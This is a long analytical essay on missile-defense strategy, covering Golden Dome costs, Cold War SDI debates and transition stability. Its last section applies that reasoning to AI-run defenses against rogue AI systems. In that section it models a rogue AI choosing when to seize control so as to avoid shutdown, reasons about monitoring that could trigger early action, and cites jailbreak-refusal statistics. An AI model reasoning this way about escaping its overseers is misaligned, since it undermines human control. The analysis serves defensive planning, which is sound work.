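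By a rough calculation from these figures, engaging one more missile at the same moment would take 3,000 more satellites, one-tenth of 30,000, and cost about $66 billion. If a rival can build another missile and its silo for $200 million, the cost-exchange ratio is 330 to 1 in the rival's favor. The calculation assumes that the rival fires its missiles together from one region, since satellites elsewhere could engage missiles fired from distant places. China's silo fields, with roughly 100 silos each, fit this assumption well. Boost-phase interceptors destroy all of a missile's warheads at once, but even with ten warheads per missile the ratio is 33 to 1.

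Cheaper launches would not lower the total much, because CBO already assumed a launch price well below today's, and launches make up less than 5 percent of the total. The estimate could also be too low. The American Physical Society's panel calculated that a defense against ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles, which burn out quickly, would need about 16,000 interceptors in orbit.

The economics are somewhat better for smaller goals. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) lists the limited attacks that some advocates want to stop. A coercive strike by Russia or China might involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads, and an unauthorized launch from a Russian submarine might involve 16 missiles carrying about 100. If the United States had all 65 of its present and planned ground-based interceptors, and the new ones worked no better than the old,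 about 26 warheads would land in the coercive strike and about 64 in the submarine launch, assuming neither attack included decoys. CBO's orbital layer could engage ten of the dozen missiles in the coercive strike, leaving two that carry about ten warheads in total.

Lamb and Grego found that advocates also listed a ragged retaliation among the attacks a defense could counter. A defense against an unauthorized launch need not worry Moscow or Beijing very much, but a defense against a ragged retaliation would be useful only after an American first strike had weakened their forces.

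### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

The United States has not yet deployed any of these interceptors in space or flight-tested one for this program. According to the Arms Control Association, 12 contractors had passed ground tests of propulsion and of data transfer from sensors to interceptors by August 2026. Flight tests are to begin in 2027. The Space Force is running the work as a four-stage competition. It will pay $126 million to each team that passes the next stage and expects to award $3.2 billion in prizes.

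Congress has provided $5.6 billion for orbital interceptors. Even if the Space Force spent all of it on finished satellites, it could buy only about 255 at CBO's average price. On average, fewer than one of them would be within reach of a given launch site.

In November 2026 the program's deputy director said that her office had committed all of the roughly $25 billion that Congress provided for Golden Dome in 2025, and that the command and control system had passed several tests, DefenseScoop reported. Funding for fiscal year 2027 is much less certain. The Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion, but wanted all but $398 million of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass spending without the usual 60 votes. In August the program's director warned that a failure to agree on funding could put the whole effort at risk. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune,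 indicated that reconciliation was unlikely. Senate appropriators then proposed about $9.8 billion through the ordinary budget and asked for an independent cost estimate.

Few people outside the Pentagon know what the money is meant to buy. CBO received its first briefing from the Golden Dome office only five days before a Senate hearing on September 29 (Novelly 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). At the hearing, Senator Angus King said that nationwide coverage seemed "not in the cards" and wondered "who is protected and who isn't?"

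Secrecy makes it harder for an enemy to design countermeasures, but it also affects how large those countermeasures will be. CBO concluded that the consequences of a large defense "hinge on an adversary's perception of the defense's capability", and rivals have little information about Golden Dome beyond a presidential order that promises a defense against everyone. A Russian or Chinese planner who takes the order at its word would prepare for a system many times more expensive than the one the program's director describes. McNamara admitted in 1967 to the same kind of overpreparation.

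### What Russia and China say

Russia and China had jointly criticized American missile defenses before, but usually in a few sentences. In 2019 they warned of an "extremely negative effect" on stability. Liang (2025) pointed out in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* that their statement of May 8, 2025, was much longer and more specific.

The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), in the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing in nature". The two governments accused the United States of a "complete and ultimate rejection" of the link between offensive and defensive weapons. They described a plan to strike first with conventional and perhaps nuclear weapons, counting on missile defenses to "repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". American strategists have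 made the first-strike argument in almost the same terms. The two governments also wrote that such policies raise "hardly surmountable obstacles" to talks on nuclear arms control.

The two governments returned to the subject when Putin visited Beijing in May 2026. According to a machine translation of the Chinese text published by Friends of Socialist China, a group that supports the Chinese government, they said that their 2025 assessments "remain relevant" and that Golden Dome was "causing significant damage to strategic stability". They wrote more than before about weapons in orbit, arguing that the plan "greatly increases the risk of armed conflict in outer space".

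The most specific threat in the two statements is to arms control, and the two countries could carry it out just by refusing to negotiate. Neither statement announces an increase in warheads. CBO judged that Russia and China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with their present forces, though they might add missiles to be sure they kept that ability.

### The case that shields do not drive arms races

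Advocates of missile defense can cite the 1970s as evidence that defenses were not what drove the arms race. The ABM Treaty removed almost all prospect of a national defense on either side, yet both countries added thousands of warheads. The Soviet Union later deployed the multiple-warhead missiles that made American strategists fear for their silos. Defenders of the treaty can answer that the race would have been worse without it, but nobody can test that claim, and the warhead counts do little to support it.

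The record after 2002 counts even more against the critics. Between 2002 and 2018 the United States went from having no defense against intercontinental missiles to having 44 interceptors. In the same years it and Russia carried out two agreements that lowered the limit on deployed long-range warheads from 6,000 each to 1,550, by the treaties' counting rules. Russia reduced its arsenal even though it objected to the interceptors throughout, and the United States cut its own forces while Russia kept its defenses around Moscow. A limited defense is compatible with deep cuts when the remaining arsenals are still much too large for it to stop.

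Russia and China also object to American defenses that could hardly affect them. Russia threatened the European sites, whose interceptors were meant for shorter-range missiles from the Middle East. The Soviet Union saw nothing wrong with its own shield, which Russia still operates, and Liang noted that China has tested an interceptor against an intermediate-range missile. If Russia and China object to whatever the United States builds, their objections are poor evidence of how dangerous any particular system is. They may be objecting to win concessions or to divide the United States from its allies.

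Critics can accept part of this argument and still worry, because a government may sincerely object to a small system that it expects to grow. When Congress removed the word "limited" from American policy in 2016, it gave Russia and China a reason to expect growth. Russian leaders may well have exaggerated their fears, but they also spent money on gliders and nuclear-powered cruise missiles that would make much less sense without missile defenses.

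China's buildup is the hardest case to attribute to a single cause. Its large expansion became visible almost two decades after the United States left the ABM Treaty and several years after it installed the last of its 44 interceptors, which is late for a simple reaction. China also faces accurate American conventional missiles, better surveillance of its mobile launchers and a possible war over Taiwan, and it has far more money than in 2002. The 2025 statement has more words on American missiles near China's and Russia's borders, and on alliances, than on Golden Dome. But a country planning to survive an American attack and then penetrate an American shield would want many more missiles for both purposes, so removing the shield would remove only part of the motive.

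American officials, by contrast, present Golden Dome as a response to China. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, defended it by citing China's heavy investment in hypersonic and space weapons, and said it was time for the government to protect Americans from them, TWZ reported. Both governments can therefore describe their programs as responses, and both may be partly right, since the action and reaction that McNamara described can happen without either side having started it.

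Golden Dome cannot have caused the part of China's buildup that satellites have already photographed, because that part came first. Any effect of the program would appear in what Russia and China build over the next decade, with fewer legal restraints than before. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia can now add stored warheads to their missiles without breaking an agreement, at a tiny fraction of the cost of an interceptor. In the May 2026 statement, China praised Russia's proposal that Russia and the United States keep to the old limits anyway.

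## Which partial defenses were judged safe, and how to build in stages

Few opponents of missile defense objected to every kind. Most supported the ABM Treaty, which allowed small defenses of a capital and a field of silos, and McNamara himself announced a thin shield against China. Critics' objections depended on what a defense protected and whose missiles it could stop.

### Defending missiles instead of cities

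A short-range defense of missile silos protects the owner's ability to retaliate but leaves its cities as exposed as before. A rival would find it much harder to disarm the owner, but one that only wants to deter an attack loses nothing, because its own retaliation can still reach those cities.

Silos are also easier to defend than cities. In the earlier example of 100 cities, the defender had to add an interceptor at every city because the attacker chose last, but a defender of silos can choose last. Suppose an enemy aims one warhead at each of 100 silos, and the defender needs only 20 missiles to survive. Twenty perfect interceptors are enough, as long as each can cover the whole field and the enemy does not know which silos they will save. To overcome them, the enemy has to aim another warhead at every silo, and the defender can respond with 20 more interceptors, so the enemy has to add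 five warheads for each interceptor the defender adds.

*Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 1981 Los Alamos National Laboratory study by Barasch, Kerr and colleagues, proposed adding to this advantage by hiding the missiles. The United States would place new ten-warhead MX missiles in some of a large set of silos. Soviet planners would not know which silos held missiles, but American operators would, and could ignore warheads falling on empty ones. With one missile for every ten silos, the Soviet Union would need ten warheads to be sure of destroying an undefended missile, and 20 if one reliable interceptor guarded it. The Los Alamos group thought this safer than planning to launch exposed missiles on warning or to attack first.

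The outer layer of their design, which would hit warheads above the atmosphere, could also defend some American cities and industry. The group counted this as a benefit, since it would limit the damage from a small attack. A Soviet planner would have disliked it, because such a layer would be hard to tell from the beginning of a national shield. According to *BMD and the Atlantic Alliance*, some Europeans similarly feared that silo defenses would grow into limited area defenses, and that an America with some protection at home would separate its own security from Europe's.

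A government that wants to reassure its rival can avoid this problem by choosing interceptors with too short a range to cover a city. It also has to protect the sensors. The Los Alamos group called the large radars the weakest part of Safeguard because nuclear explosions from the system's own long-range interceptors would have blinded them.

### Thin defenses against accidents and small arsenals

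A shield that stops an accidental launch does not weaken deterrence, because no government relies on accidental launches to deter anyone. Much the same is true of a shield against a few missiles from a third country. According to Ellis's *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy* (2025), American policy since the presidency of George H. W. Bush has favored homeland defenses only against these threats and relied on nuclear retaliation to deter Russia and China.

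An interceptor works equally well against a missile fired by mistake and one fired in retaliation. In *The Case for Deploying SDI in the 1990s*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Holmes (1987) argued that a few hundred interceptors would be more than enough to stop the warheads of one errant Soviet submarine. If each interceptor had the 55 percent success rate used earlier, 400 of them would let through about four of 100 warheads. They would do just as well against 100 warheads that had survived an American first strike.

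The size of a thin defense therefore matters greatly to a small nuclear power. Issues in Science and Technology's *Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective* recommended capping an American midcourse defense at about 20 interceptors, to limit the reaction in Russia and China. Against five North Korean warheads, 20 interceptors could take four shots at each and would have about an 81 percent chance of stopping them all. They would make little difference against Russia, which could expect hundreds of warheads to survive a first strike. But China had only about 20 long-range missiles when the United States left the ABM Treaty. If an American first strike had left it with five, 20 interceptors would have had the same 81 percent chance of stopping its whole retaliation. Planners have to compare the size of a shield with the number of weapons a rival would have left after a first strike.

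Location can limit the threat a defense poses in ways that capping the number of interceptors cannot. Boost-phase interceptors on land or at sea have such a short reach that a battery near North Korea could not hit missiles launched from silos deep inside Russia or China. The same article recommended boost-phase defenses on land, ships and aircraft partly for this reason, and judged space-based ones more destabilizing because they can cover the whole world.

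### What makes the transition dangerous

Advocates of the Strategic Defense Initiative wanted defenses that did much more than protect missile silos or stop accidental launches, so they had to find a safe way to make the transition.

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 warheads, plus other weapons reserved for destroying the opponent's missiles or shield. Both build shields at the same pace. Each pair of numbers in the table shows how many warheads land on a country if it strikes first, then how many land if its enemy strikes first.

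| Warheads each shield can stop | Missiles and shields hard to destroy | Half the missiles exposed | Shields exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 / 1,000 | 500 / 1,000 | 950 / 1,000 |
| 500 | 450 / 500 | 0 / 500 | 450 / 1,000 |
| 950 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1,000 |

When the missiles and shields are hard to destroy, a first strike eliminates only 50 warheads, and striking first makes little difference until the shields are almost finished. When a first strike can destroy half the missiles, the danger comes when the shields are half built, because a country that strikes first then escapes damage, while one that waits suffers 500 explosions. When a first strike can destroy the enemy's shield, the danger grows as the shields improve and remains after they are finished.

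Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, studied this problem for RAND using the forces of the 1980s. They found that if the superpowers added highly survivable defenses to their existing ballistic missiles, the United States could reach a state in which it would survive a missile attack, without either side ever having a great incentive to strike first. A stable transition became less likely if the defenses were vulnerable, or if both sides kept deploying weapons that could destroy silos and did nothing to protect their own silos. RAND's 1990 study, which looked at defenses deployed in competition, was more pessimistic.

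### Nitze's criteria

Reagan's officials adopted two tests meant to keep the transition safe. A defense had to be survivable and "cost-effective at the margin", which meant a cost-exchange ratio below 1. *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a chapter from a biography of Paul Nitze published by Cornell University Press, calls these tests the "Nitze Criteria" and dates them to 1985.

In *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a secret White House directive on how officials should describe the program, Reagan explained that the first test was meant to protect crisis stability and the second to give the Soviet Union a strong reason not to add warheads.

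The tests soon became inconvenient. In December 1986 defense secretary Caspar Weinberger briefed Reagan on a first phase that could begin as early as 1993. It would put 210 satellites with ten interceptors each in low orbit and up to 1,000 interceptors on the ground, for roughly $32 billion to $60 billion. Weinberger also wanted a new test of whether each stage would be an integral part of a complete system that protected "people and continents".

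This test did not measure whether the unfinished system would be safe. But Weinberger's point about cost was fair, because the cost of the first stage includes equipment that later stages will share. Suppose the satellites and radars cost $20 billion and each interceptor costs $5 million. The first 1,000 interceptors then cost an average of $25 million each, and the next 1,000 only $5 million each. If a Soviet warhead costs $10 million and one interceptor is enough to stop it, the first stage fails the cost test and the second passes.

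In January 1987, National Security Council staff members Tobey and Steiner accepted the point in *SDI Briefing* but opposed dropping the test. They wrote that Reagan's criteria had protected the program from the charge that it was destabilizing and had largely settled whether to pursue it.

Tobey and Steiner had more serious doubts about whether the satellites would survive an attack. The Pentagon argued in half a page that 32 Soviet interceptors around Moscow and 20 antisatellite interceptors posed only a limited threat to about 220 satellites. It left out ballistic missiles aimed at targets in orbit, reloads for the Moscow launchers, and a large Soviet laser. Tobey and Steiner warned that such weapons could open a gap in the orbiting shield. In *National Security Decision Directive 261*, Reagan soon restated the requirements that defenses be survivable, cost-effective, and militarily effective.

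### Cutting missiles while building shields

The other way to make the transition safer was to remove the missiles that made it dangerous. If the rivals in the table each agreed to scrap their 500 exposed warheads, a first strike could destroy few of the remaining 500, and a complete shield would need to stop only half as many warheads. But cuts make cheating matter more. If each side has 500 warheads and a shield that can stop 450, a government that hides 50 extra warheads doubles the number that would land.

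Nitze set out a plan of this kind in a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. In the first ten years, the superpowers would make radical cuts in offensive weapons. They would then go through a transition, relying increasingly on non-nuclear defenses, and might finally eliminate nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech includes a private note in which Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, called reconciling the defense program with deep cuts the "central problem." The Soviets were arguing that an American shield would force them to build more missiles. Dam added that both goals were articles of faith for Reagan, and that the government's process for reconciling them could not address basic questions.

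Reagan and Gorbachev argued over the order of these steps at Reykjavik. Reagan proposed that both sides eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles over ten years, and that either could then deploy defenses. This order largely avoids the dangerous middle of the table, because neither side would have a shield while large missile forces remained. Reagan compared the shield to the gas masks that countries had kept after banning poison gas.

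The Soviet offer would have eliminated all strategic weapons by the end of 1996. According to the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, Washington objected that the offer limited defense research and included no commitment that either side could begin moving to defenses afterwards. Even the American plan was demanding. According to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the country could give up its ballistic missiles by 1996 without more risk or without more cost, but not both.

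Gorbachev dismissed Reagan's offer to share the technology, answering at Reykjavik that the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or milking machines.

Even an honest offer might not have produced a stable balance. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that equal shields would have made a first strike more rewarding for the Soviet Union. For stability, the two governments would have had to negotiate unequal shields or first make their missile forces more alike.

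### The case that partial defenses deter

Advocates believed that a partial defense was useful in itself, not only as a step toward something better. In October 1983 a team of outside experts reporting to the Pentagon concluded that "intermediate" defenses could strengthen deterrence on their own. The team's summary report, *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security* (Hoffman 1983), describes a hypothetical defense with four layers, each stopping half of the warheads that reach it, so that about 6 percent would get through. If the Soviet Union fired 5,000 warheads at cities, about 300 would land and destroy much of urban America.

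The same shield would do much better against an attack on military targets, because a Soviet planner who wanted to be confident of destroying a particular command post could not rely on average results. Hoffman estimated that the planner would have to fire at least 30 warheads at it, and two or three times as many for high confidence. If each warhead has an independent one-in-sixteen chance of getting through, 30 give an 86 percent chance of at least one hit, and 60 give 98 percent. At 60 per target, 5,000 warheads could attack only 83 targets with high confidence, though a planner might need to destroy hundreds.

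This argument is good for an attacker who needs a precise result and can choose not to attack. It is less reassuring about a leader who thinks war is inevitable and wants only to reduce the damage. The report also accepted a version of the critics' objection, agreeing that a defense that worked very well up to some size of attack but failed quickly above it might reduce stability if it covered vulnerable missiles. The 44 interceptors in the earlier example are a defense of this kind.

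Hoffman suggested starting with defenses against shorter-range missiles in Europe, which the ABM Treaty allowed, and with protection for American command centers. Each stage would be useful even if the next one failed. Thompson (1985), in *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense*, a Heritage Foundation paper, proposed defending missile silos first, to protect the American missiles that had to deter a Soviet attack on the unfinished shield, and adding a light defense of cities later. Thompson also wanted early deployments because they would create jobs, and with them a political constituency for the program. That constituency would help keep the program going, but it would also make a promise to stop at a small shield harder to believe.

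Holmes did not believe that a shield able to stop many Soviet missiles would lead the Soviet Union to start a world war. He expected the shield to be 90 percent effective, and cited an estimate that Moscow would need 19 times as many warheads to have a 90 percent chance of a successful attack. But against the 10,000 warheads he had in mind, such a shield would let about 1,000 through. He would have deployed the ground-based interceptors first because the technology was almost ready, although he thought beginning in space made more strategic sense.

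He conceded that the cost-exchange ratio would favor the attacker "momentarily" after deployment began. The history since then suggests that this period can be long. He expected three layers by about 2000, but the United States had only 44 ground-based interceptors in 2018. Another Heritage Foundation paper of the period, *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, argued that cheaper computers, sensors and launches were shifting the ratio toward defense. Launches did become much cheaper, yet the budget office's figures for Golden Dome's orbital layer still imply a ratio far in the attacker's favor.

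### More than two nuclear powers

Later advocates have put less weight on cost and more on the number of nuclear-armed rivals. Payne (2021), in *Redefining "Stability" for the New Post-Cold War Era*, argued that Americans still call weapons "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" by a standard from the 1960s, which assumed two cautious superpowers. He considers that standard a poor guide to rogue states with missiles, or to governments that threaten a limited nuclear strike to seize territory.

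In *Nuclear Games*, Spring (2008) tried to test defenses in such a world. The Heritage Foundation ran four games between November 2004 and January 2005. Seven players represented countries roughly like those of East Asia, plus Russia and the United States. The offensive weapons were the same in all four games, and only the defenses changed.

| Game | Who could have defenses | Result |
|---|---|---|
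| 1 | Nobody | War |
| 2 | The American player only | War |
| 3 | Other players, but not the American one | No war |
| 4 | The American player and others | No war |

Spring concluded that defenses did not cause instability and may have reduced it. The evidence is weak, because each arrangement had only one trial and the players could learn from earlier games. Spring was also the game manager and could disallow moves that disrupted the test of the hypothesis. In the second game, the closest to a national American shield, hostile attitudes among the players peaked at 19, compared with no more than four in the first game, and every player except the American one died. Spring blamed miscalculations unrelated to the shield. The results support sharing defenses widely more than they support one country building its own.

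The newest arguments concern small nuclear strikes meant to frighten the United States out of a regional war. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argued that a shield forces an enemy to "go big" or not attack at all. Current American interceptors already have some of this effect. If they perform as in the earlier example, an enemy that uses no decoys has to fire about 19 warheads for about three to land. A president would be much more likely to answer 19 warheads than three with massive retaliation, so the enemy may decide against firing any. If it attacks anyway, the nuclear exchange starts at a higher level.

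Peters also pointed out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the early Cold War, despite its great nuclear advantage. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that an advantage automatically leads to a first strike, though it does not show how the rival would behave in a crisis. He also worries that Russia and China together might be able to disarm the United States when neither could alone. That is a strong reason to protect American missiles, bombers and command centers, but a weaker one to protect cities.

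Ellis accepts that complete protection is unrealistic and wants enough defense to make China and Russia doubt that nuclear threats would work. Ellis argues for going beyond ground-based interceptors because they could not keep up with Chinese and Russian arsenals. But weapons in orbit have the most trouble passing Nitze's tests.

### Glaser's objection to good defenses

Both sides in these debates mostly assumed that a world with excellent defenses would be better, if governments could reach it safely. The American political scientist Charles Glaser disputed this in "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" (1984). He considered a case in which both superpowers had defenses that worked very well.

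Such a balance would be fragile. If each country has 1,000 warheads and a shield that stops 1,000, a rival that finds a way to land 50 more can cause a catastrophe in a country that had been completely safe. Without shields, the same 50 would raise the number landing from 1,000 to 1,050, which hardly matters. Governments would have to worry about small changes they can now ignore, and would have strong reasons to race. Agreements would be harder to reach because minor cheating could be decisive.

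Glaser also argued that war might become more likely if leaders feared it less. Suppose a nuclear war without shields would do 100 units of harm and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The average harm is 0.1 units a year. If shields cut the harm of a war to 20 units but raise its chance to one in 100, the average doubles to 0.2. If they raise the chance only to one in 400, the average falls to 0.05. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the argument depends largely on how much one trusts mutual vulnerability to prevent war. Payne trusts it much less than Glaser did. Glaser's objection applies only weakly to silo defenses or a very thin shield, since both leave the superpowers able to destroy each other.

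### A working rule

Whether a shield is safe depends less on the percentage of warheads it stops than on what it defends, how well it can survive an attack, and the order in which its owner builds it. For example, two shields might each stop half of an attack. One that guards silos with short-range interceptors makes a first strike less attractive. One that covers cities with satellites a rival can easily destroy gives both governments reasons to shoot early if its owner could disarm that rival.

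The safest order is to start, before building any interceptors, with missiles, submarines and command posts on both sides that can survive a first strike. Silo defenses and a thin shield against accidental launches can come next. Both sides then have to cut their offensive weapons before either thickens its city defenses, because a shield that is thin against 1,000 warheads may be nearly complete against 100. A side that builds whatever technology is ready first may reach the dangerous stage, a thick defense of its cities, before taking any of these steps.

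## AI-run defenses against rogue systems and hackers, left half-built

Missile shields worry rivals because they weaken a government's ability to retaliate, which others want it to keep. An AI defensive shield, meaning defenses that advanced AI runs or designs, could also face an opponent that nobody wants to leave armed, such as a rogue AI system. Such a system pursues its own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the world could defend itself against a rogue AI system.

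K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a document, designing a chip or checking a program for errors. He thought most earlier studies had wrongly pictured it as a single mind with goals of its own. In his view, agents that act on their own for long periods would be just "a class of service-providing products", as quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, and companies could make progress without relying on them.

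A rogue system might take over a world where nothing else came close to its abilities. But if people had already spent years applying equally strong AI services to security, it would face defenders as capable as itself, with far more computers and a head start. Drexler concluded that a well-prepared world need not fall to such a system, even if nobody had learned how to give AI systems reliably good goals.

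In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) agreed that AI services might be safer and easier to control than an agent, and might help against rogue systems, but he worried that malicious people could misuse them. A service that finds flaws in software for anyone who asks will also find them for criminals. The AI products of 2026 make this worry more pressing, because one model can translate a document, repair a program and break into a network. Its instructions and safeguards are the main limits on what it does, and people can remove them.

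### What the shield would contain, and how it could be incomplete

The largest part would probably be software repair. AI services would search programs for flaws, then write, test and install repairs. Other services would monitor AI systems and the computers they run on, to detect any system that copied itself or began collecting money and computing power. Biological defense would protect against engineered diseases through early detection of unusual outbreaks, faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air.

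Drexler's conclusion is about a world that has finished preparing. A half-built shield could fall short in coverage, strength or speed, or its builders could abandon it.

Gaps in coverage matter most when an attacker can choose its target. Suppose a criminal group has time to attack ten of 100 hospitals, and half of them install a defense that always works. If the group can tell which ones, it attacks ten of the other 50. The number of victims stays the same, while the risk to each undefended hospital rises from 10 to 20 percent. A rogue system may need only one place to run, so monitoring 95 of 100 data centers might do little to stop it. Gaps matter less in defenses against disease. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, a measure that prevents 40 percent of infections lowers that number to 0.9. The outbreak then dies out, which also protects people who took no precautions.

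A shield can also cover everything but be too weak to stop an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI reported that Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for its hacking ability, refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also watches high-risk accounts more closely, so the true figure could be much lower.

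A shield that is too slow might detect an attack and identify a way to stop it, but act only after the damage is done. This can happen when a person has to approve each response.

Abandonment harms software defenses more than missile defenses. An interceptor in a silo may still work ten years after its program loses its budget, but unmaintained software gets less safe every month because attackers keep finding flaws in it.

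### Which nuclear mechanisms still apply

Nuclear rivals rely on each other's ability to retaliate to keep the peace, but nobody is safer if criminals or rogue AI systems keep that ability. Defenders should therefore disarm a rogue system in a single strike if they can.

Under Schelling's rule for preemption, a leader strikes first once suspicion of an attack passes a threshold. A low threshold is frightening between nuclear powers because a mistake starts a war, but an AI company that switches off a harmless system by mistake may cause only an interruption. If the interruption does one unit of harm and a successful rogue system would do 100, the company should switch off any system it thinks has more than a 1 percent chance of being rogue.

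Switching off a suspect system does far more harm if it runs a hospital's computers or an electricity grid. If that harm is 20 units, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported a similar argument by Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Defenders work on live systems, and a bad repair can shut down the system they are trying to protect. Chismon wrote that some company directors would see little difference between this and an attack, except that they can berate the defenders.

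Chismon added that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defender's often does not. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows the defense. Britain is building a system of AI agents called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon said that organizations could not yet rely on automated defense of this kind and should not wait for it.

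He advised starting with low-risk uses, and his agency judges risk partly by whether an action can be undone. In Schelling's terms, being able to undo an action makes a mistake less harmful. A company that can restart a suspect system within minutes can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than one that needs a week.

### An attacker whose chances will shrink

The timing problem does carry over. A shield that will work next year gives an attacker a reason to act this year.

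Suppose a rogue system can make one attempt to seize control of something vital, and its developers will shut it down if it fails. Its chance of success is 5 percent now. In two years, it will be 20 percent if nobody builds a shield and 2 percent if defenders finish one. The system would therefore wait if nobody were building a shield, but act now if one were under construction.

| Defense | Chance now | Chance in two years | When the system acts | Chance of disaster |
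|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | Later | 20% |
| Weak shield | 5% | 8% | Later | 8% |
| Strong shield | 5% | 2% | Now | 5% |
| Strong shield, secret | 5% | 2%, though the system expects 20% | Later | 2% |

The strong shield brings the attempt forward by two years but cuts its chance of success from 20 to 5 percent. With other numbers, the shield still cannot increase the danger, as long as building it does not raise the attacker's chances today. The attacker either strikes now or waits, whichever is more likely to succeed, and the shield only lowers the chances of a later attack. This reasoning does not apply to a rival state considering a preventive attack, because that state might have been content with peace if nobody had built the shield.

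The table also shows that once the shield is good enough to make the attacker act now, improving it further doesn't lower this attacker's chance of success, which stays at 5 percent. Defenders then gain more from quick measures that lower the present chance, such as disconnecting vital equipment from the internet.

Secrecy led nuclear planners to prepare for larger threats than they faced, but in this example it helps because the attacker meets a defense it did not expect. Defenders can seldom keep a broad software defense secret, though, because they have to send patches to everyone who uses the software.

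The shield can raise the danger if the rogue system would otherwise have stayed quiet. Suppose the system values success at 100, running undisturbed at 30 and shutdown at 0. Without a shield, its best attempt is worth 20 on average, less than staying quiet, so it never makes one. If new monitoring is certain to expose it within two years, staying quiet no longer protects it, so it acts now, even though an attempt is worth only 5 on average. This raises the chance of disaster from zero to 5 percent.

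Defenders could avoid this by offering a discovered system something better than shutdown, such as a promise to store it and perhaps restart it later under supervision. If the system valued that promise at more than 5, it would do better to wait. But the system would have to believe the promise, which raises the same difficulty that Fearon found between states. Nobody knows whether real AI systems would reason this way.

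A second attacker makes abandonment more costly. Suppose one rogue system exists today and another will appear in two years.

- With no shield, the first one waits, each has a 20 percent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 36 percent.
- With a finished shield, the first acts now at 5 percent and the second faces 2 percent, which makes about 7 percent.
- If the defenders abandon the shield after the first system has acted, the second has a 20 percent chance, and the total is 24 percent.

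The abandoned shield still leaves the world better off than no shield, but only because the threat it posed led the first system to act early. It also makes an early failure more likely, which could warn the defenders in time to restart the work.

### Repairs that reveal the flaw

The timing argument holds only if building a shield does not help the attacker today, which is not true of software repair. When a company publishes a repair, called a patch, anyone who studies it can learn where the flaw was. The patch protects customers who install it but leaves the others in more danger than before.

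Whether publishing a patch does more good than harm depends on d, the chance that attackers would have found the flaw by themselves, and f, the share of computers that install the patch too late. If attackers who know of the flaw break into every unprotected computer, keeping quiet exposes a share d of computers on average, and publishing exposes a share f. If d is 5 percent and f is 10 percent, publishing doubles the harm. If attackers have AI that raises d to 50 percent, publishing cuts the harm by four-fifths. Powerful AI therefore strengthens the case for repairing everything quickly, even though it also helps attackers exploit the flaws that patches reveal.

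AI has probably raised both fractions. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported in November that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, had warned that people can now find flaws "tolerated for far too long" at a once unimaginable scale. Horne added that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Each company that uses the software has to install these fixes, often after checking that they will not break anything else.

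Attackers also exploit flaws much faster than they used to. The security firm Mandiant estimated that they took an average of 63 days in 2018 and 2019, but only five in 2023. *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article that the equipment maker Siemens Energy contributed to the trade journal POWER Magazine, puts the time at 15 minutes with AI and the recovery time for utilities at months. The 15-minute figure is a vendor's figure for what AI can do, and most attacks are probably slower.

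The next table shows what these times would mean if patching halved the number of unprotected computers every seven days, or every six hours.

| Half of the remaining computers install every | Attacks begin after | Still unprotected at that point | Average time a computer is exposed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 63 days | 0.2% | half an hour |
| 7 days | 5 days | 61% | 6 days |
| 7 days | 15 minutes | 99.9% | 10 days |
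| 6 hours | 15 minutes | 97% | 8 hours |

Against attackers who need 15 minutes, even very fast patching leaves almost every computer exposed when the attacks begin. But it shortens the average exposure from ten days to eight hours, which limits how many computers the attackers can reach. When the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test on December 1, the NCSC advised companies to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Owners have more time to patch equipment that can't be reached from the internet.

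The table makes many organizations look safer than they are, because some computers never receive the patch. Microsoft patched the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, about two months before the attack disabled computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The attackers had learned of the flaw from leaked American government hacking tools, not from the patch. Almost all of the damage fell on organizations that had not installed the patch or were running software too old to receive it automatically.

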